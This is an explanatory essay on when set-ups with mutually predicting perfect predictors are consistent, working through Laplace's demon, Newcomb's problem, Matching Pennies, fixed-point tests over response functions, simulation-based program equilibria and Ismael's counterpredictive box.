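# Perfect Predictors That Predict Each Other: When Such Set-ups Are Consistent

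## Laplace's demon, Newcomb's predictor and the meaning of "coherent"

A perfect predictor, or infallible predictor, is an agent or device whose predictions about a stated subject are never wrong. Such predictors have long appeared in thought experiments about determinism and rational choice. The two best known are Laplace's demon and the being in Newcomb's problem. Laplace's demon is the usual name for an intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about two boxes of money that entered philosophy in 1969. Each of these cases has a single predictor, but a set-up in which two perfect predictors predict each other can be inconsistent.

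Suppose Anna and Ben each lay a coin on a table at the same moment, heads or tails up. Each has predicted which side the other will show, and neither is ever wrong. Anna wants the coins to match, so she shows the side she expects from Ben. Ben wants them to differ, so he shows the opposite of the side he expects from Anna. No outcome fits this description. If the coins match, Ben expected the side Anna showed and should have shown the opposite. If they differ, Anna expected the side Ben showed and should have shown it too.

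The argument proves that four claims cannot all be true together: Anna is never wrong, Ben is never wrong, Anna always copies what she expects Ben to do, and Ben always does the opposite of what he expects Anna to do. It gives no more reason to reject the perfect predictions than to reject Ben's rule, so it does not show that nobody could predict Ben. If Ben wanted a match too, both players could still be infallible, and two outcomes would be consistent. If Anna merely guessed while Ben stayed infallible, the set-up would also be consistent, and Ben would win every time.

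Game theorists call this game Matching Pennies. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a paper on machines that reason about one another, uses it to make a similar point. A perfectly rational machine cannot both play the game and predict its opponent perfectly, even though knowing every detail of the opponent's design should make perfect prediction possible. Game theorists usually solve this by letting the players choose at random, which changes what there is to predict.

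### Determinism and predictability

Laplace, writing about probability, imagined a vast intelligence to explain why people need probabilities. He held that the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. An intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse that much data, would have one formula for the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. According to Laplace, a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's orbit, and only our ignorance makes the two look different. He thought human minds could move towards such an intelligence but would always remain infinitely far from it.

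The evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet of 1682 would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed this. The comet was easier to predict than Ben in one respect, because nothing Clairaut published could affect it. What Ben does depends, through Anna's coin, on what Anna has predicted about him.

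Laplace's picture involves both determinism and predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. This definition doesn't involve a predictor, whereas predictability requires that something or someone can know the future in advance. The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism through predictability in 1982, but *Causal Determinism* treats equating the two as a manner of speaking and holds that they are not logically connected at all for finite agents inside the world. Laws could fix the whole future even if no agent in the world had the computing power to work it out. Such an agent may be unable to predict even a small, well-defined part of the world when tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Conversely, parts of a world governed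 partly by chance could be highly predictable.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, gives a reason for the gap that has nothing to do with computing power. A "natural oracle" is a part of the universe that can predict all the universe's future events from knowledge of its past. Determinism alone does not make a natural oracle possible, even one with unlimited memory and speed. In a Newtonian universe, a list of every event up to some moment does not settle what happens a fraction of a second later, because the laws also allow a universe that contains all of those events and another body whose pull changes the result. The list settles the future only if we add that nothing else exists, and a resident could collect facts forever without being in a position to add that.

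This argument is strong against a predictor inside the universe that deduces the whole future from the laws. It is weaker against the predictors in most decision problems, which only need to be right about a single choice by one person. Such a predictor can also be called "never wrong" because of its record, without proof that error was impossible.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A predictor has already forecast the choice and filled the opaque box accordingly: with the million if the forecast was one-boxing, with nothing if it was two-boxing. The player knows all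 this but does not know what the forecast was. (In Nozick's own version both boxes were opaque, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out, which makes no difference to the structure.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
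| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever prediction was made, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet if the predictor is good, most one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers leave with $1,000.

The modern debate over Newcomb's problem involves three theories of rational choice and remains unsettled. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes, and recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what it is evidence for, and recommends one-boxing because that is evidence that the money is in the box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory of the same name as a rival to both. This theory rates an act by what follows if one's decision procedure yields it, and also recommends one-boxing, because an accurate predictor has in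 effect run the same procedure.

Unlike the game with the coins, Newcomb's problem remains consistent when the predictor is infallible. Infallibility rules out two of the table's four outcomes, $0 and $1,001,000, because each requires a false forecast. The other two involve no contradiction. The player can take one box and find the million, or take both and find the opaque one empty. The forecast affects the money but nothing the player sees before choosing, so the player cannot react to it.

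### Three complaints about perfect predictors

A set-up is the full description of a case: the agents, what each can do, what each predicts, and who learns what. It is coherent, or consistent, if it holds in at least one possible world, meaning a complete way that things could have been. That world need not be likely or much like ours. In small cases, such as the coins, we can check for coherence by going through the outcomes. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on extending quantum theory, makes the general point that if agents can predict one another in all possible worlds, that alone restricts what the actual world can be like. The actual world has to contain both a correct prediction and a timeline that the prediction does not disrupt. No outcome for Anna and Ben meets that restriction.

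Whether such a set-up is consistent depends on the exact wording of its description. Suppose the description includes a machine "built to do the opposite" of any forecast fed into it, and a perfect predictor who feeds it one. Some world satisfies this description, because the machine could jam and do what the predictor forecast. Ismael compares this with the time traveller who sets out to kill a grandfather and slips on a banana peel. If the description instead has a machine that "does the opposite", no world satisfies it. Authors easily switch between the two wordings, and this causes a good part of the disagreement over whether such cases are paradoxical.

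Critics object that perfect predictors are incoherent, but they often confuse this objection with two others, that no physical device could make the predictions and that no program could.

The physical objection concerns the laws of nature and the resources they allow. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to predict its actual future. That may well be true, but the description of a predictor is still coherent, since the predictor might stand outside the world or live in one with more permissive laws. Newcomb's problem also remains relevant to decision theory. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory says that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, not just realistic ones, and by that standard what matters about a strange case is whether it is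 possible.

The complaint about programs comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. Each run either finishes or doesn't, so a being that always knew the answer is not a contradiction, but it could not be a program. A narrower version of the complaint applies to programs that predict each other by running each other. Suppose Anna and Ben are two such programs, and both want to match. Anna's program starts Ben's, which starts a copy of Anna's, which starts a copy of Ben's, and so on, so neither ever lays down a coin. This method of prediction fails, but the set-up still has two consistent outcomes, and two programs that expected heads and played heads would reach one of them.

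The complaint that a description contradicts itself is the strongest of the three, because no device or program can satisfy such a description, whatever the physics. But a description that no device or program can satisfy may still be consistent. Neither the physical complaint nor the computational one implies the other on its own. A program may exist but need more time than is physically available, and a proof that no program exists applies to devices only if devices can do no more than programs can.

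### Four questions to ask of any predictor

Most confusions about a case clear up once we specify what the predictor predicts, whether it is inside the world it predicts, who learns the prediction, and how accurate it is supposed to be. The predictors discussed so far differ a good deal on these points.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Inside the world? | Who learns the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
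| Laplace's demon | Everything | Laplace does not say | Nobody else, so far as Laplace says | Perfect |
| Ismael's natural oracle | All future events | Yes | In the puzzle case, a machine that does the opposite | Perfect |
| Newcomb's predictor | One choice | Yes, since it fills a box | Nobody else before the choice | From 90 percent to perfect, by author |
| Anna and Ben | Each other's coin | Yes | Neither announces anything | Perfect |

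A predictor can predict an act or the rule behind it. "Ben will show tails" is a prediction of an act. "Ben would show tails if he expected heads" is a conditional prediction, a forecast of what someone would do given a certain input, whether or not the input arrives. Anna and Ben can know each other's rules completely, and so make every such conditional prediction correctly, without any contradiction. The set-up fails only when they must also be right about the coins.

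Whether the predictor is inside the world matters because a predictor inside it can affect the events it forecasts, while a demon that watches from outside and sends nothing in cannot. A predictor inside the world may also have to forecast its own behaviour.

A prediction is sealed if the predicted agent does not learn it before acting, and revealed if the agent does. The prediction in Newcomb's problem is sealed. However, an agent can sometimes learn a prediction without being told it. Anna never tells Ben which side of his coin she expects him to show, but if he knows that she always shows the side she expects from him, he can infer her prediction from his own forecast of her coin. Similarly, if the opaque box were transparent, Newcomb's player could infer the prediction from its contents.

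Authors are least careful about specifying the predictor's accuracy. Nozick asked readers only to have "enormous confidence" in the being. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* puts this at 90 percent, and Yudkowsky and Soares use 99 percent. In the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor, a superintelligence called Omega, has been right on all of 100 observed occasions. This record doesn't show that Omega is perfect, because a predictor with an independent 99 percent chance of being right each time would get all 100 right about 37 percent of the time.

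The predictor's exact accuracy hardly matters to the coherence of Newcomb's problem, but allowing for a small error does not make Anna and Ben's case consistent. If they play many rounds by the same rules, the coins match in exactly the rounds where Anna's prediction is right and differ in exactly the rounds where Ben's is. So if Anna is right in a fraction *p* of the rounds and Ben in a fraction *q*, then *p* + *q* = 1. Two predictors who are each right 99 percent of the time are therefore as impossible here as two perfect ones. If they are equally accurate, each is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

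## Testing whether two agents can predict each other

Going through the outcomes one at a time works for two coins but becomes slow with more agents or more acts. A more general test uses response functions. A response function is a rule that gives an agent's act for each thing it might learn or predict, such as Ben's rule of showing the opposite of the side he expects from Anna. The test has five steps:

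1. List the agents and the acts open to each.
2. Write down each agent's response function, with an act for every prediction the agent could make.
3. Require every prediction to be true, by putting the actual act in place of the predicted one.
4. Solve the resulting equations.
5. Count the solutions: none, one or several.

Each solution is a fixed point, an assignment of predictions and acts under which every prediction is true and every agent follows its response function. A set-up is consistent if it has at least one fixed point and inconsistent if it has none. If it has exactly one, only one outcome is possible, but if it has several, the set-up doesn't determine which of them occurs.

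For two agents the equations are short. Let *a* be Anna's act and *b* Ben's. Anna's response function *f* turns her prediction of Ben's act into an act of her own, and Ben's function *g* does the same for him. If neither is ever wrong, step 3 gives

*a* = *f*(*b*) and *b* = *g*(*a*).

Substituting the equation for *b* into the one for *a* gives *a* = *f*(*g*(*a*)). Applying Ben's rule to Anna's act, and then Anna's rule to the result, must give the same act again, which is why it is called a "fixed point".

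If an author says only that two agents predict each other perfectly, without specifying their response functions, the description is consistent because functions that satisfy it are easy to find. Any contradiction must come from what the author adds about how the agents use their predictions.

### The sixteen cases

Here 0 means heads and 1 means tails. When each agent has two possible acts, an agent can have only four response functions: always 0, always 1, copy the other agent's predicted act, or do the opposite. Anna and Ben can each have any of the four, so there are 16 pairs. Each cell below gives Anna's act and then Ben's at every fixed point.

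| Anna's rule | Ben: always 0 | Ben: always 1 | Ben: copy | Ben: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Always 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Copy | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 | none |
| Oppose | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |

Twelve pairs have exactly one fixed point. In each, at least one agent has a constant rule, which determines that agent's act, and we can then work out the other's. Newcomb's problem is one of these pairs. The player cannot react to a sealed forecast and so has a constant rule, while the predictor copies the player's choice.

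If both agents copy, the equations *a* = *b* and *b* = *a* are equivalent, and any matching pair of coins solves them. If both oppose, any pair that differs is a solution. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor may each want to take the side the other leaves free. Each can predict the other's choice perfectly, and they pass without trouble.

If Anna copies and Ben opposes, then *a* = *b* and *b* = 1 − *a*, so *a* = 1 − *a*. Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. Its only solution is one half, which doesn't correspond to either side of the coin but becomes useful once players may choose at random. There is also no solution in 0 and 1 if Anna opposes and Ben copies.

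Mutual prediction is possible in fourteen of the sixteen pairs, so it is not inherently contradictory. In each of the other two pairs, one agent matches and the other differs.

Philosophers often choose contrary agents on purpose, so "two in sixteen" isn't the chance that one of their examples is contradictory. The share also depends on the number of acts. With three acts each, 156 of the 729 pairs of response functions, or 21 percent, have no fixed point. With ten acts each, the share is about 33 percent. A result from game theory gives the limit. A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player chooses at random and none could gain by changing only their own act. When every agent answers its prediction with its best reply, the fixed points are exactly the pure Nash equilibria. According to *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025), if the payoffs are independent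 random draws from a continuous distribution, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of acts or players grows. The chance that there is no fixed point therefore approaches about 37 percent.

The average number of fixed points is one, however many acts there are. In the table above, for example, the sixteen pairs have sixteen fixed points in total. As the number of acts grows, contradictory set-ups and set-ups with several fixed points both become more common.

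### More agents, and agents who take turns

Writing out every case for five or ten agents is impractical, but there is a shortcut when each agent has only two possible acts. The first step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second agent's act depends on its prediction of the first. It is a "copy" arrow if the prediction pushes the second agent towards the same act, and an "oppose" arrow if it pushes towards the opposite act. The next step is to follow the arrows and look for loops. A loop is negative if it has an odd number of "oppose" arrows, and positive otherwise.

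Biologists use the same diagrams for genes that switch each other on and off. René Thomas suggested two rules about these diagrams, and Julio Aracena proved the versions for on-off networks. According to *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (Richard, 2015), these versions say that a network with no negative loop has at least one fixed point, and a network with no positive loop has at most one. A network with no loops therefore has exactly one.

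Ruet (2015) reports in *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks* that a network consisting of a single loop has two fixed points if the loop is positive and none if it is negative. Suppose several people sit in a ring, and each wants to show the opposite side to the one they expect their left-hand neighbour to show. Four perfect predictors can do this in two ways, but three cannot do it, because three "oppose" arrows make the loop negative.

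In larger networks, a negative loop can make a set-up inconsistent, but doesn't always. Suppose Anna copies Ben when she expects tails from a third player, Carla, and otherwise shows heads. Ben still opposes Anna, so the loop between them is negative. If Carla always shows heads, then Anna shows heads, Ben shows tails and every prediction is true. But if Carla always shows tails, Anna's and Ben's predictions can't both be true. So an author who finds a negative loop still has to solve the equations to find out whether the set-up is consistent.

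The test can also be applied to games in which players take turns. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) gives an example in which Peter can end the game at once or let Mary move. If foreseeing that Mary would pick a certain outcome gave Peter a reason to end the game first, she would never get to pick it. The forecast could not be true, so the paper eliminates that outcome. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), which traces this approach to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, describes the search for outcomes that would still occur if the players anticipated them as a fixed-point problem.

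### When several outcomes fit

A set-up with several fixed points is coherent, but it doesn't determine what the agents will do. Suppose Anna and Ben each copy what they expect the other to show. If both expect heads, both show heads and both are right, but the same is true of tails. Nothing in the set-up explains why they show one rather than the other, so we can't work out from it what Anna will do or what she will win.

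Knowing each other's rules doesn't help Anna and Ben either. Anna could know that Ben copies, and that he knows she copies, and still be unable to deduce which side he'll show. If she expects heads and he expects tails, both are wrong. To be infallible, they must also reach the same fixed point, and an author who calls them infallible assumes they do without explaining how. One remedy is to add a convention, such as that both expect heads whenever heads and tails fit equally well.

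Physicists have met the same pair of problems in work on time travel. *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* (Baumeler and Tselentis, 2020) studies loops in which an event is among its own causes. A "grandfather antinomy" is a loop with no consistent history. For example, a robot travels back in time and takes its younger self apart, so that it never makes the trip. An "information antinomy" is a loop with more than one consistent history. Someone finds a book by the bed containing the proof of a famous conjecture, and later travels back in time and leaves it there. The story would be just as consistent if the book were in another language or proved a different conjecture. A theory with such loops cannot predict what will happen or even give probabilities for it.

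They model the agents' choice of response functions separately from the arrangement that determines what each agent learns. They then prove that an arrangement has several fixed points under some choice of response functions if and only if it has none under another. In the table, two copiers have two fixed points, and so do two opposers. Switching one agent in either pair to the other rule leaves none.

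Part of their proof uses a similar reversal. Suppose doing *x* leads an agent to learn one thing, and doing *y* leads it to learn another. If the agent does *x* on learning what *x* leads to, and *y* on learning what *y* leads to, both histories are consistent. If it does *y* in the first case and *x* in the second, neither history is consistent.

How serious this is depends on whether the agents are free to adopt any rule. If Anna and Ben are certain to copy, it doesn't matter that another rule would lead to a contradiction, and the set-up only lacks a way to choose between heads and tails. But thought experiments about rational choice usually let the agent adopt any rule, since their purpose is to find the best one. In those cases, an ambiguous result for one rule is evidence that another rule will lead to a contradiction.

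### Infinite regress is a different problem

Many people who find mutual prediction paradoxical are thinking of an infinite regress, in which Anna thinks about what Ben thinks about what Anna thinks, and so on. This regress is a defect in a method of making predictions. It is different from a contradiction, which is a defect in the description of the case, and either can occur without the other.

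Two copying programs that run each other forever produce a regress but no contradiction, because two outcomes in the table would fit both programs' rules.

A contradiction can arise without a regress if both programs have the table of sixteen cases. Each program reads the other's code, identifies which of the four rules it follows, and looks up the matching cell. (This assumes very simple code, since the halting problem rules out a method that works on every program.) If Anna's program copies and Ben's opposes, both find "none" and stop almost at once, but they still can't both predict the coins correctly while following their rules.

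Two programs that run each other can avoid an endless regress if each sometimes acts without running the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read its opponents' code. One such program, which Oesterheld had proposed earlier, plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in that run. When two of these programs meet, each run may start another, but eventually one takes the ε branch and the whole chain finishes.

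In the coin example with ε at 5 percent, each program lays down heads immediately 5 percent of the time and otherwise runs the other program and follows its own rule. A chain contains 20 programs on average, counting the original. If both programs copy, the last program in the chain lays down heads and every program before it copies that, so the result is always heads. The device ends the regress and also determines which of the two fixed points the programs reach.

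If Anna's program copies Ben and Ben's program opposes Anna, the chain still finishes. But the simulated Ben in Anna's program makes different random draws from the real Ben, and each program's forecast is right only about half the time. Stopping the regress therefore does not remove the contradiction.

The method also has trouble with three players. A program with two opponents to simulate starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is less than one half, so the runs can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines the depth of the simulation in advance. Each simulated program gets a shortened version of the sequence, so it stops earlier than the program that ran it.

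Two programs can also print each other's text without an infinite regress. Neither has to contain the other's full text, because a program can store a piece of text once and use it twice, as instructions to follow and as material to print. Yusuke Endoh's *quine relay* extends this to a longer loop. It is a Ruby program that prints a Rust program, which prints a Scala program, and so on through 128 programming languages. The last program, in REXX, prints the original Ruby program character for character.

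The relay shows that two finite agents can each have a complete description of the other, which answers only the objection that mutual knowledge needs infinite space. It doesn't show that they can predict each other's acts, because an agent can have a program's text without knowing what the program will do.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one of the earliest arguments that mutual perfect foresight is paradoxical, in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. He took his example from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, pursued by his enemy Moriarty, and can either stay on to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If he goes to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there. Holmes should foresee this and get off early, but Moriarty should foresee that too and wait at the earlier station, which gives Holmes a reason to go to Dover after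 all. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain, however much the two men knew. He returned to the argument in a 1935 essay and concluded that perfect foresight is incompatible with economic equilibrium, a state in which everyone's plans fit together.

The test confirms that the example is contradictory. Moriarty copies because he wants to be where Holmes is, and Holmes opposes because he wants to be somewhere else. This is one of the two pairs with no fixed point, so if both men act on their forecasts, one of them must be wrong.

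But Morgenstern's general conclusion does not follow, because the contradiction comes from what Holmes and Moriarty want, not from the endless chain of reasoning. Suppose Holmes were trying to meet his friend Watson instead. Each would go to Dover if he expected the other there, and each could think about the other's thoughts for as long as before. Yet both could correctly predict the meeting, whichever station it was at.

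In many economic situations, two agents can predict each other without contradiction. Suppose two farmers sell the same crop, and each plants 12 fields minus half the number he expects the other to plant. If both predict correctly, then *a* = 12 − *b*/2 and *b* = 12 − *a*/2, and the only solution is 8 fields each. Step-by-step reasoning leads to the same answer. A farmer who expects the other to plant 12 fields plants 6, one who expects 6 plants 9, one who expects 9 plants 7.5, and so on, with the numbers getting closer to 8. The same kind of reasoning never settles for Holmes and Moriarty, because it keeps switching between the two stations.

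In 1937 the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished perfect foresight from correct foresight. People in equilibrium only have to be right about the things their own plans depend on. A fixed point requires something close to this, and the farmers meet the requirement because each is right about a single number.

Morgenstern's argument is still good against anyone who assumes perfect foresight is always possible. An economist who assumes perfect foresight in a model has to check that the model doesn't include a pair like Holmes and Moriarty.

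### Habryka and Nesov on mutual prediction

A similar overstatement appeared, and was corrected, in November 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025), a post about dealing with an adversary who can predict everything you do, included a short proof that if one agent can predict another, the second cannot predict the first. Habryka argued that perfect mutual prediction would lead to an infinite regress and conflict with the halting problem.

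Vladimir Nesov objected in the comments on *Diagonalization* that this holds only if one of the agents acts against what the other would have predicted, and that otherwise there may be no problem. He pointed out that the halting problem concerns a predictor for all programs, including one that does the opposite of its forecast, and that people can often prove whether a particular program halts. He also denied that mutual prediction leads to a regress by default, giving the example of two programs that print each other, neither of which is the "bigger" one.

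Nesov was right. In the simplest counterexample to the original claim, Anna always shows heads and Ben copies her. Each can predict the other perfectly without having to run the other.

Habryka agreed and rewrote the proof using rock, paper, scissors. If one player foresees rock and plays paper, the other foresees paper and plays scissors, which contradicts the first player's prediction of rock. Habryka concluded only that the two players can't both predict each other perfectly and both act on those predictions to win.

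The fixed-point test supports the amended claim. Each player's response function gives the act that beats the predicted one. Applying the function twice takes rock to paper, then scissors; paper to scissors, then rock; and scissors to rock, then paper. No act returns to itself, so there is no fixed point. The wording still wrongly presents the example as a game without Nash equilibria. Rock, paper, scissors has no pure equilibrium, but it has one in which both players choose at random.

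Nesov's condition is consistent with the table, where two agents who both oppose can predict each other. Nesov was talking about an agent who defies the other's prediction of it, whereas "oppose" means doing the opposite of what the other agent does. If Anna copies, her coin shows what she predicted of Ben, so he makes her prediction false by opposing her coin. If she opposes, her coin shows the reverse of what she predicted, so he makes her prediction true by opposing it. Among the sixteen pairs, an agent defies the other's prediction of it only in the two with no fixed point.

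## When the agent is told the prediction

A contradiction can arise with a single predictor if it must tell an agent what the agent will do. A contrary agent does the opposite of any forecast it hears, so the forecast is false however well informed the predictor is. Karl Popper raised a version of this problem in 1950, and Michael Scriven raised another in 1965. Ismael's 2019 paper presents the problem using a very simple machine.

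### The red and green box

The machine is a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Ismael points out that deterministic laws clearly allow such a box, since anyone can write a deterministic program that outputs 1 when given 0, and 0 when given 1. But the same laws seem to allow Laplace's demon to foresee everything the box does. What happens if the demon has to give the box its forecast?

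The philosopher Richard Holton used a similar example, and Takács gives a version with exact times in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. At 11:59 a predictor must press one of two coloured buttons to record which of two bulbs will light at noon. A small circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb. The predictor knows every law of physics, has all the computing power it needs and knows what the circuit is for, but its forecast is still wrong. Ismael, who learned of the puzzle from Holton, says Holton uses it against the fatalist idea that determinism should make us resigned to the future.

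The fixed-point test is shorter here than for two coins, because only one response function matters. If *P* is the forecast and *f*(*P*) is what the agent does on hearing it, a true forecast has to satisfy *P* = *f*(*P*). Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, derive the same equation. For the box it becomes *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. The four possible rules are the same as for the coins, except that the agent now reacts to a forecast of its own act:

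| What the agent does on hearing the forecast | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|
| Always flashes red | Red |
| Always flashes green | Green |
| Complies with the forecast | Red or green |
| Defies the forecast | None |

When an agent makes a single choice between two acts, three of the four rules allow a true forecast. With more acts, the share of rules that allow a true forecast falls, but never below 63 percent. Rummens and Cuypers treat the agent who complies as an exception and say that equations of this kind generally have no solution, which is too strong for a single choice.

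Their view is more plausible for a long series of forecasts. They discuss the "book of life" that the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined in 1968, a full and correct account of a person's life that the person reads without making any of it false. This is coherent, but every choice in the book must have a forecast that stays true after the person reads it, which is much easier to arrange if the forecasts don't affect the person's choices. Suppose the book covers 100 choices between two options, and the reader's rule for each is an independent random draw from the four in the table. The chance that every choice has a true forecast is then 0.75 to the power of 100, or about one in three trillion.

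### Why more data and computing power do not help

Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor, a demon, unlimited data and computing power, and then ask what it does when it finds that no forecast it announces will come true. They suppose it has a default, such as announcing "red". The whole course of events is then settled, with the demon saying "red" and the box flashing green. Anyone who knows the set-up can work this out, including the demon. But the demon can't correct itself by announcing "green", because the box would then flash red.

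Ismael's explanation is that to predict the box, the demon has to know what someone will feed into it, which is the demon's own forecast. So it can't calculate the flash from the data without first working out its own prediction, and as soon as it does, it has a reason to predict something else. More data and faster calculation don't help. The difficulty disappears if someone else supplies the forecast. A demon that knows a friend is about to feed in "red" can correctly predict green.

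Some who wrote about Scriven's paper, including the philosopher David Lewis and the statistician I. J. Good, thought the outcome depended on whether the predictor or the agent could calculate faster. The predictor might secretly make a second forecast that allows for the agent's reaction to the first, the agent might find out about that one too, and so on until one of them ran out of time. Rummens and Cuypers rule out this race by setting a deadline for the forecast. If the demon has to answer by 11:59, the box has a minute to react. Without a deadline, the demon could wait until the box no longer had time to respond, but this would hardly count as predicting.

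The demon can still know what the box will do. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor inside the world can work out the correct answer and store it in memory, but can't reveal it without making it false. In the example with the default, the demon knows the light will be green while it announces "red". The box is therefore consistent with a demon that knows everything and sometimes says false things. A contradiction follows only if we also assume that the demon announces what it predicts.

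The same dependence can also make errors impossible. Ismael imagines asking an oracle what answer is about to appear on its screen. Whatever it displays will be true, so it can display any answer. She thinks making a decision is similar. Other people may struggle to predict your decision, but you can't get it wrong, because your answer is the decision. A predictor has the same freedom as the oracle when the agent always complies with its forecasts.

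### Ismael's answer

The box is puzzling because determinism seems to guarantee that the demon will succeed. Deterministic laws allow the box. If they also allow a natural oracle, it seems that some possible universe should contain both, with a wire carrying the oracle's forecasts to the box. But the starting conditions of any such universe would have to ensure that the oracle's forecast was wrong or the box broke down.

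Time travel involves similar restrictions, and Ismael uses an example from the philosopher John Earman. A rocket fires a probe into the past unless its safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If every part works, the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't. Universes with such a rocket are possible, but their starting conditions must prevent the mechanism from working as designed. An oracle wired to the box would create much the same situation by sending information about the future into the past of a machine built to change that future. But ordinary deterministic laws, in a universe without time travel, don't restrict starting conditions in this way. Ismael concludes that one of the assumptions must be false, and she rejects the one that says determinism makes natural oracles possible.

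In Newtonian physics, the demon fails because it can never establish that its list of past events is complete. Special relativity limits what the demon needs to know. Nothing travels faster than light, so the flash can be affected only by events in its past light cone, the region from which signals can have reached it. If the demon knew everything in a complete cross-section of that region, it could calculate the flash. But it has to make its forecast before the flash, and the forecast's past light cone is too small to contain a complete cross-section.

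For example, suppose the forecast is due at 11:59 and the flash at noon. By 11:59, signals sent a year before the forecast can have reached the demon from up to one light-year away. The flash can depend on things up to one light-minute further out, which adds a shell about 18 million kilometres thick. A burst of radiation from that shell could arrive between 11:59 and noon and disrupt the box, and the demon could have had no warning of it. Choosing an earlier date moves the shell further away but doesn't remove it.

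Ismael rejects the view that the burst was already on its way and the demon was merely ignorant of a settled fact. Events in the shell are too far away for a signal to travel between them and the forecast in either direction. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether such an event happened before or after the forecast, and none of them is uniquely right. She therefore describes information about the universe's total past state as partly "information from the future". This is the most debatable step in her argument, but the demon lacks the data whether or not we accept it.

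Ismael then distinguishes three claims that people often combine under the name "determinism":

| Claim | What it says | True in Newtonian mechanics and in relativistic electromagnetism? |
|---|---|---|
| Local microdeterminism | A system's initial state, together with everything that affects it from outside, fixes how it develops | Yes |
| Laplacean determinism | The state of the whole universe at one time fixes its future | Yes |
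| Causal determinism | Earlier events necessitate every event | No |

The first claim implies the second, because nothing affects the whole universe from outside. Neither implies the third, which is the only one that would give a predictor inside the world enough information to make its predictions. According to Ismael, Laplace avoided the mistake of inferring the third claim from the others, because he required his intelligence to know the positions of *all* the items in nature.

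### A small closed laboratory

Ismael's argument depends on influences that the demon can't foresee. Suppose instead that the demon and the box are in a laboratory whose walls block everything that could affect the lights, including radiation from distant space. The demon can be right even though it can't be certain that the walls will hold.

In one experiment in this laboratory, a friend feeds the box a forecast that the demon knows in advance, and the demon writes down what the box will do. The demon should be right every time. In a second experiment, the demon has to feed the box its own forecast, and it is wrong every time. The walls and the data are the same in both experiments, so missing data can't explain the difference. The demon fails in the second because its own forecast affects the flash, which is the other half of Ismael's account.

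In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst makes a similar objection using a miniature universe. It is modelled on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is occupied or empty and its next state depends on its eight neighbours. This universe has clearly labelled edges, so a resident could travel across it and work out the state of every cell at some past time. Ismael could reply that the resident doesn't know that nothing lies beyond the edges. Dorst answers that the resident could guess this correctly. If the resident then calculates correctly, the forecast should be true, but the box will still make it false.

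This objection succeeds against any account that relies only on what the demon can know. It also creates difficulties for Ismael's stronger claim, in the abstract of a talk titled *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), that there could never be a Laplacean demon in the world under any theory. A resident of Dorst's miniature universe could hold a complete and correct description of the past, and nothing Ismael says about light cones or unseen bodies seems to rule this out.

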